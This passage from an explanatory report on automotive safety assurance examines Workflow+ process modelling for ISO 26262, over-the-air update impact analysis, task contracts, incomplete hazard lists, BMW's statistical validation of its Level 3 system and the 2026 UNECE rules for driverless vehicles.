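Impact analysis would be harder for over-the-air updates than for a new model year. In a workshop, a technician can inspect the car beforehand, check whether the update worked and restore the old software if it didn't. Annable and colleagues pointed out that software must do all of this for a remote update. It must establish which components the car has, what condition they are in and whether the car is in a safe state to begin. It must also reverse a failed update, because the driver could otherwise be stranded somewhere dangerous. The driver may not know how the car is supposed to behave after an update. Suppliers and makers of third-party apps may also send their own updates, with code that the carmaker cannot inspect.

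Every update also creates a new variant of the car. The researchers plan to store pieces of the safety process that several variants share, such as a common hazard analysis, and to record which variants use each piece. When a shared piece changes, a query could list the affected variants. The tool could also assemble each variant's argument from shared and unique parts, so engineers would not have to copy and maintain it by hand.

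They wrote in May 2024 that they were "not quite there yet." The unfinished work included this support for product families and a way to package data. Impact analysis needs small pieces of data, such as a single rating, but engineers exchange whole documents and install whole components, some from suppliers. The framework therefore has to record which document and which part of the car each piece belongs to.

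The researchers were also still working on generating arguments semi-automatically, which they considered nearly essential if updates became frequent. Designers could then build metamodels in many different ways, and the researchers thought a little more regularity would allow more automation. The slides describe a plan but no trial on an actual update. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), from outside the group, takes a formal approach to product families and cites the SAFECOMP study.

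### Turning safety duties into everyday tasks

A flag in a safety model is useful only if someone acts on it, and software developers may never open the model. Many of them use agile methods, working in short cycles from a changing list of tasks. *Using Boundary Objects for Continuous Compliance in Automotive Development* (2024), by Shenouda, Santilli and colleagues including Paige, Lawford and Wassyng, proposes linking the safety process to agile development through a boundary object, which is something that groups with different working methods can share, each using it in its own way. Here it is a structured model that preserves the rules and procedures of the safety process and translates them into a form that agile teams can use. In the braking example, it might turn the flagged controllability rating into a task for a named engineer. The paper demonstrates the approach with an example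 and discusses its potential benefits.

In the master's thesis *Using Boundary Objects for Continuous Compliance in Automotive Development*, Shenouda (2026) took the idea further by applying it to the safety analysis of an automotive propulsion system. The model already works with JIRA, which tracks tasks, and GitHub, where developers store and review code. Shenouda reported better traceability between safety documents and engineering tasks, and less manual effort when a project's needs changed. The abstract gives no figures for either, so the thesis is stronger evidence that the link works on a realistic case than that it saves time. Like a signed review, a completed JIRA task doesn't guarantee that the analysis was done properly, because a hurried engineer can close it anyway.

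## What the work supports about certifying driving automation

In *Model-Driven Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, Annable and colleagues make their boldest claims for Workflow+. They believe that existing notations and tools "fall far short" of what current and future vehicles need, and describe Workflow+ as much more rigorous, less ad hoc and easier to update after a change. Their worked example, the four-step risk rating described earlier, includes no camera, machine learning or driverless car, and engineers could use the same steps for ordinary power steering. The example therefore supports the claims about rigour and traceability better than the claim about autonomous vehicles.

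The group concedes that the modelling takes substantial effort and that Workflow+ does not itself ensure that a workflow addresses safety. Experts can use it to plan a workflow and judge whether that workflow is good enough. A carmaker could leave out any test of the camera in heavy rain, carry out the remaining tasks perfectly and still have an instance that conforms to its metamodel.

### From a well-run process to a safe car

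Diskin and colleagues put product checks inside the process because following a process is only indirect evidence about the car. Direct evidence would come from driving many copies of the car for a long time in varied conditions, and a new model has no such record. In their rebuilt GSN example, a fault tree analysis estimates the probability of a hazard with its protection system in place. An automatic query then compares the result with a target of one in a million, so a team can do the analysis correctly and still fail the check.

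The formalism does not show whether a well-run process produces a safe car, so Diskin and colleagues rely on experience with similar systems and on experts to analyse whatever is new. Engineers have decades of experience with brake controllers but much less with driverless cars, so more depends on the experts' judgement of the new parts. Diskin and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally managed the risks of new products by changing them in small steps, which is hard to do with autonomous driving.

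Even a good process depends on its reviews, and a valid derivation carries over any errors in them. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety argument relies on 100 independent judgements, each with a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The tool would report conformance whether or not there was an error. If a second reviewer independently caught nine out of ten errors, the chance of at least one remaining would fall to about 10%.

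Real errors are rarely independent. Reviewers with the same training and accident data tend to miss the same things, so a second reviewer may catch far fewer than nine in ten errors. But many errors are harmless. A severity rating that is too high costs the carmaker money but endangers nobody. The 63% is therefore not the chance that the car is dangerous, but it is a good reason not to assume that every judgement is correct because every review approved it.

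### Contracts between tasks

Paige later led an attempt to make the process models more exact. *Interface Contracts for Workflow+ Models* (Paige, Polack and colleagues, 2022) addressed a limitation found during an industrial project. Workflow+ recorded what each task used and produced, but not what had to be true before the task could properly begin or what counted as finishing it. The existing constraints applied to a completed record, so a team halfway through a project would always violate some of them and needed to know which violations should stop work.

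An interface contract gives a task a precondition, which must hold before it starts, and a postcondition, which must hold before it counts as done. The example is hazard identification under ISO 26262. Applied to the emergency braking function, it works like this:

1. Hazard identification may start once the definition of the item lists at least one functional behaviour, such as "brakes when a collision is imminent".
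2. The engineers list the hazards, and reviewers check that each one describes the whole vehicle. This review has no precondition, and it is finished when the reviewers have recorded an answer.
3. A second review, of completeness, may start only when every hazard has passed the first. If the list includes "the controller's memory is corrupted", which describes a component, the completeness review has to wait.
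4. The completeness reviewers set an attribute called "NoHazardMissing" to true or false. Either answer completes their review, but hazard identification itself is complete only if the answer is true.

The contracts keep doubtful hazards out of later work. They could also let a supplier promise what its hazard analysis will deliver without revealing its methods to other companies. In change impact analysis, a cautious query on a large model can flag a very large part of the assurance case. Paige and colleagues hoped that contracts would make this analysis more precise, but they had not yet tried this.

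Whoever writes a contract decides how strict it is. An item definition that lists only one of the braking function's ten behaviours would satisfy the precondition in step 1. Paige and colleagues suggest a stricter version, in which engineers must settle every functional behaviour before anyone can set NoHazardMissing to true.

They also report a problem that contracts may not solve. In earlier work, they found several cases where domain experts and users of Workflow+ understood the same model differently, and the difference emerged only in discussion. A tool can check an instance against a model without detecting that two teams interpret the model differently.

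### The hazard that nobody listed

When reviewers set NoHazardMissing to true, they mean that they could not think of a missing hazard. Paige and colleagues say nobody can know whether the list of hazards is complete. Checklists and brainstorming help, but they can't prove that nothing is missing. A description of the operating environment can't be known to be complete either, because it simplifies an infinitely complex world. They say that accidents with self-driving cars typically happen in situations the designers had not foreseen, though they give no figures.

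Every hazardous event pairs a hazard with a driving situation, so the two gaps compound each other. If engineers forget one situation, they miss every hazardous event that includes it.

Paige and colleagues call this uncertainty "aleatory", which is questionable. They define aleatory uncertainty as variation in the underlying system, for example from apparently random events, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge. Whether a pedestrian will step into the road tomorrow is aleatory in this sense. But when a hazard is missing from a list, the engineers simply don't know about it. By the paper's own definitions, that uncertainty is epistemic, even though nobody can eliminate it completely. The paper cites a classification with one scale for aleatory or epistemic and another for reducible or irreducible. Paige and colleagues keep only the first scale, and they seem to use "aleatory"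 to mean "irreducible".

A team that classifies missing hazards as chance might record them as a permanent limitation and stop looking for them. More road testing can reveal a missing hazard, which then stays on the list, whereas more data about pedestrians will improve an estimate of how often they step out but won't change how often they do. The paper's practical advice is better than its label. For each type and source of uncertainty, the safety case should contain a sub-argument that acknowledges it and explains what the team did to reduce its effect. To reduce the subjectivity of reviews, for example, the team might provide detailed guidance or use several reviewers with a moderator.

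### From ISO 26262 to unknown scenarios

Unknown hazardous scenarios are the central difficulty of SOTIF, and there is little evidence that Workflow+ helps with them. The risk rating and the hazard identification example both encode parts of ISO 26262, and Aoanan also used that standard to frame the lane keeping study. None of this work models the process in ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard.

Extending the method to ISO 21448 looks possible in principle, because that standard also describes activities with inputs and outputs. Engineers specify the function, evaluate its hazards, look for triggering conditions, test known scenarios, search for unknown ones, judge the remaining risk and monitor the cars after release. Workflow+ could represent each activity as a task with its own data and reviews, but two features of the standard would need care.

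The first is repetition. Under ISO 21448, engineers change the system and try again whenever the risk is too high, and they return to earlier activities when problems are found on the road. Workflow+ does not allow loops in the flow of data between tasks, so each round would probably need a separate execution of the process. The second is that the standard requires a judgment of how much risk remains from scenarios nobody has seen, which a true-or-false entry cannot express. Workflow+ can store a probability and compare it with a target, as in the fault tree example, but someone still has to produce a credible number.

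Other researchers have worked on producing such numbers for components that use AI. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, observe that a single error by a recogniser is usually harmless, so the relevant hazard is a pattern of errors over time. If the camera software misses a stopped car in one frame, the vehicle can brake slightly harder a moment later, but if the software keeps missing the car, it eventually becomes too late to prevent a collision by braking.

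Engineers using their method model a scenario, such as approaching a stationary vehicle, and inject faulty behaviour to find out how long an interruption in braking the car can tolerate. From that they derive the broadest set of error patterns in each component that would cause such an interruption. This gives an upper limit on how often the recogniser may produce those patterns, which engineers can test against and cite in a safety case. Workflow+ could store the limit and the test results and link them to the scenario. But the analysis starts from a scenario, so it cannot by itself identify one that nobody has thought of.

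### How BMW quantified the risk

BMW took a more statistical route to approval for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the approach behind the system's development and approval. They argue that existing standards alone cannot validate a system at Level 3 or above. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to fix every error they identify, but a perception system will always make some.

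They explain the method with a simplified example. A car has a camera, a radar and a lidar (a laser scanner), and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. The team estimates their failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, so that a sensor with no recorded misses does not count as perfect. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing only the complete car would require about 100,000 stops without a failure to reach the same estimate, or 100 times as much data.

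This reduction depends on the sensors failing independently. If some condition, such as an unusual posture, hid a pedestrian from two sensors at once in one of every 1,000 encounters, the system would fail about 90 times as often as calculated. Werling and colleagues call independence an assumption for a first analysis, and their full method examines how the sensors' failures depend on one another.

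Engineers then simulate each hazardous scenario many times and compare the predicted injuries with those caused by human drivers. In another example with illustrative figures, human drivers cause 0.15 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, while the simulation predicts 1.12 from a single scenario, more than seven times as many. The engineers trace most of the risk to the car's speed and add a rule limiting how much faster it may travel than traffic in the next lane.

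Workflow+ could record that the engineers ran this simulation and that a reviewer approved it, but it was the simulation that revealed that the design was not good enough. BMW's approach also uses process evidence. Werling and colleagues note that there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability, so they rely on the processes in ISO 26262 to deal with bugs. A framework like Workflow+ could help document that part of the work and track which estimates a design change affects.

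Werling and colleagues also cannot guarantee a complete list of hazards, and know of no method that can, so they keep monitoring the system after release. In one of their examples, a team examines every case in which a car in the fleet brings itself to a safe stop, and switches the system off on particular stretches of road if these stops cluster there unexpectedly. They report that the BMW system is performing within expectations, but give no field data to support this.

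### A top-level argument

Workflow+ also needs a way to connect all this evidence to the claim that the car is safe. Annable and colleagues left this step open in their 2024 slides, which is awkward for a method meant to be less ad hoc than GSN.

If they adopted the Overarching Properties, the top claim would rest on intent, correctness and innocuity, and each process would supply evidence for one or more of them. For emergency braking, the division might look like this:

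| Property | Question about the braking function | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intent | Is the specified braking behaviour safe in the traffic the car will meet? | Hazard analysis, scenario studies, road data |
| Correctness | Does the car brake as specified? | Software verification, tests of the controller and camera |
| Innocuity | Could anything else in the system cause unacceptable harm? | Analysis of diagnostic functions and unused code |

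Three fixed headings would make it harder to overlook a whole type of evidence. They might also give SOTIF a clearer place in the argument, since an inadequate specification is a failure of intent. Machine learning errors are harder to classify. If a recogniser mistakes a photograph of a cyclist for a real one, engineers could call this a failure of correctness only if they had specified what counts as a real cyclist. The properties do not determine how much evidence is enough. Intent is the hardest of the three to establish for a driverless car, because it depends on a description of the environment that Paige and colleagues say nobody can complete.

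### Approval by an authority

Regulators have moved towards safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's (UNECE) vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

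The forum adopted a UN Regulation, under which national authorities approve types of vehicle, and a Global Technical Regulation, which gives countries common requirements to put into their own law. These countries include Canada and the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. A UNECE official said in Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) that both had endorsed the rules, along with China, the European Union, Japan and the UK.

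Under the new rules, a manufacturer must:

- run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the driving system;
- test the system credibly, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, says means virtual, track and road tests;
- present structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk;
- monitor and report on its performance in use, and fit a device that stores data about automated driving.

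Meeting these requirements is different from conforming to an ISO standard. ISO publishes standards but does not approve cars. A carmaker can declare that its work meets ISO 26262 or pay an outside assessor to check, and either may help persuade an authority. The authority then makes a legal decision under its own rules. BMW's Level 3 system, for example, had to satisfy a UN regulation on automated lane keeping as well as the ISO standards. Even approval has limits. In FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation's advocacy director called those regulations the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

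Workflow+ seems well suited to some parts of certification. Auditors could use its records to see who carried out and reviewed each task, and could follow its traceability links from a problem reported on the road to the claims it undermines. But an instance that conforms to the carmaker's own metamodel shows only that the carmaker followed its plan. To decide whether a driverless car's emergency braking poses an unreasonable risk, an authority would also need to know how well the camera detects pedestrians in rain and at night, and why the reviewers thought that was good enough.
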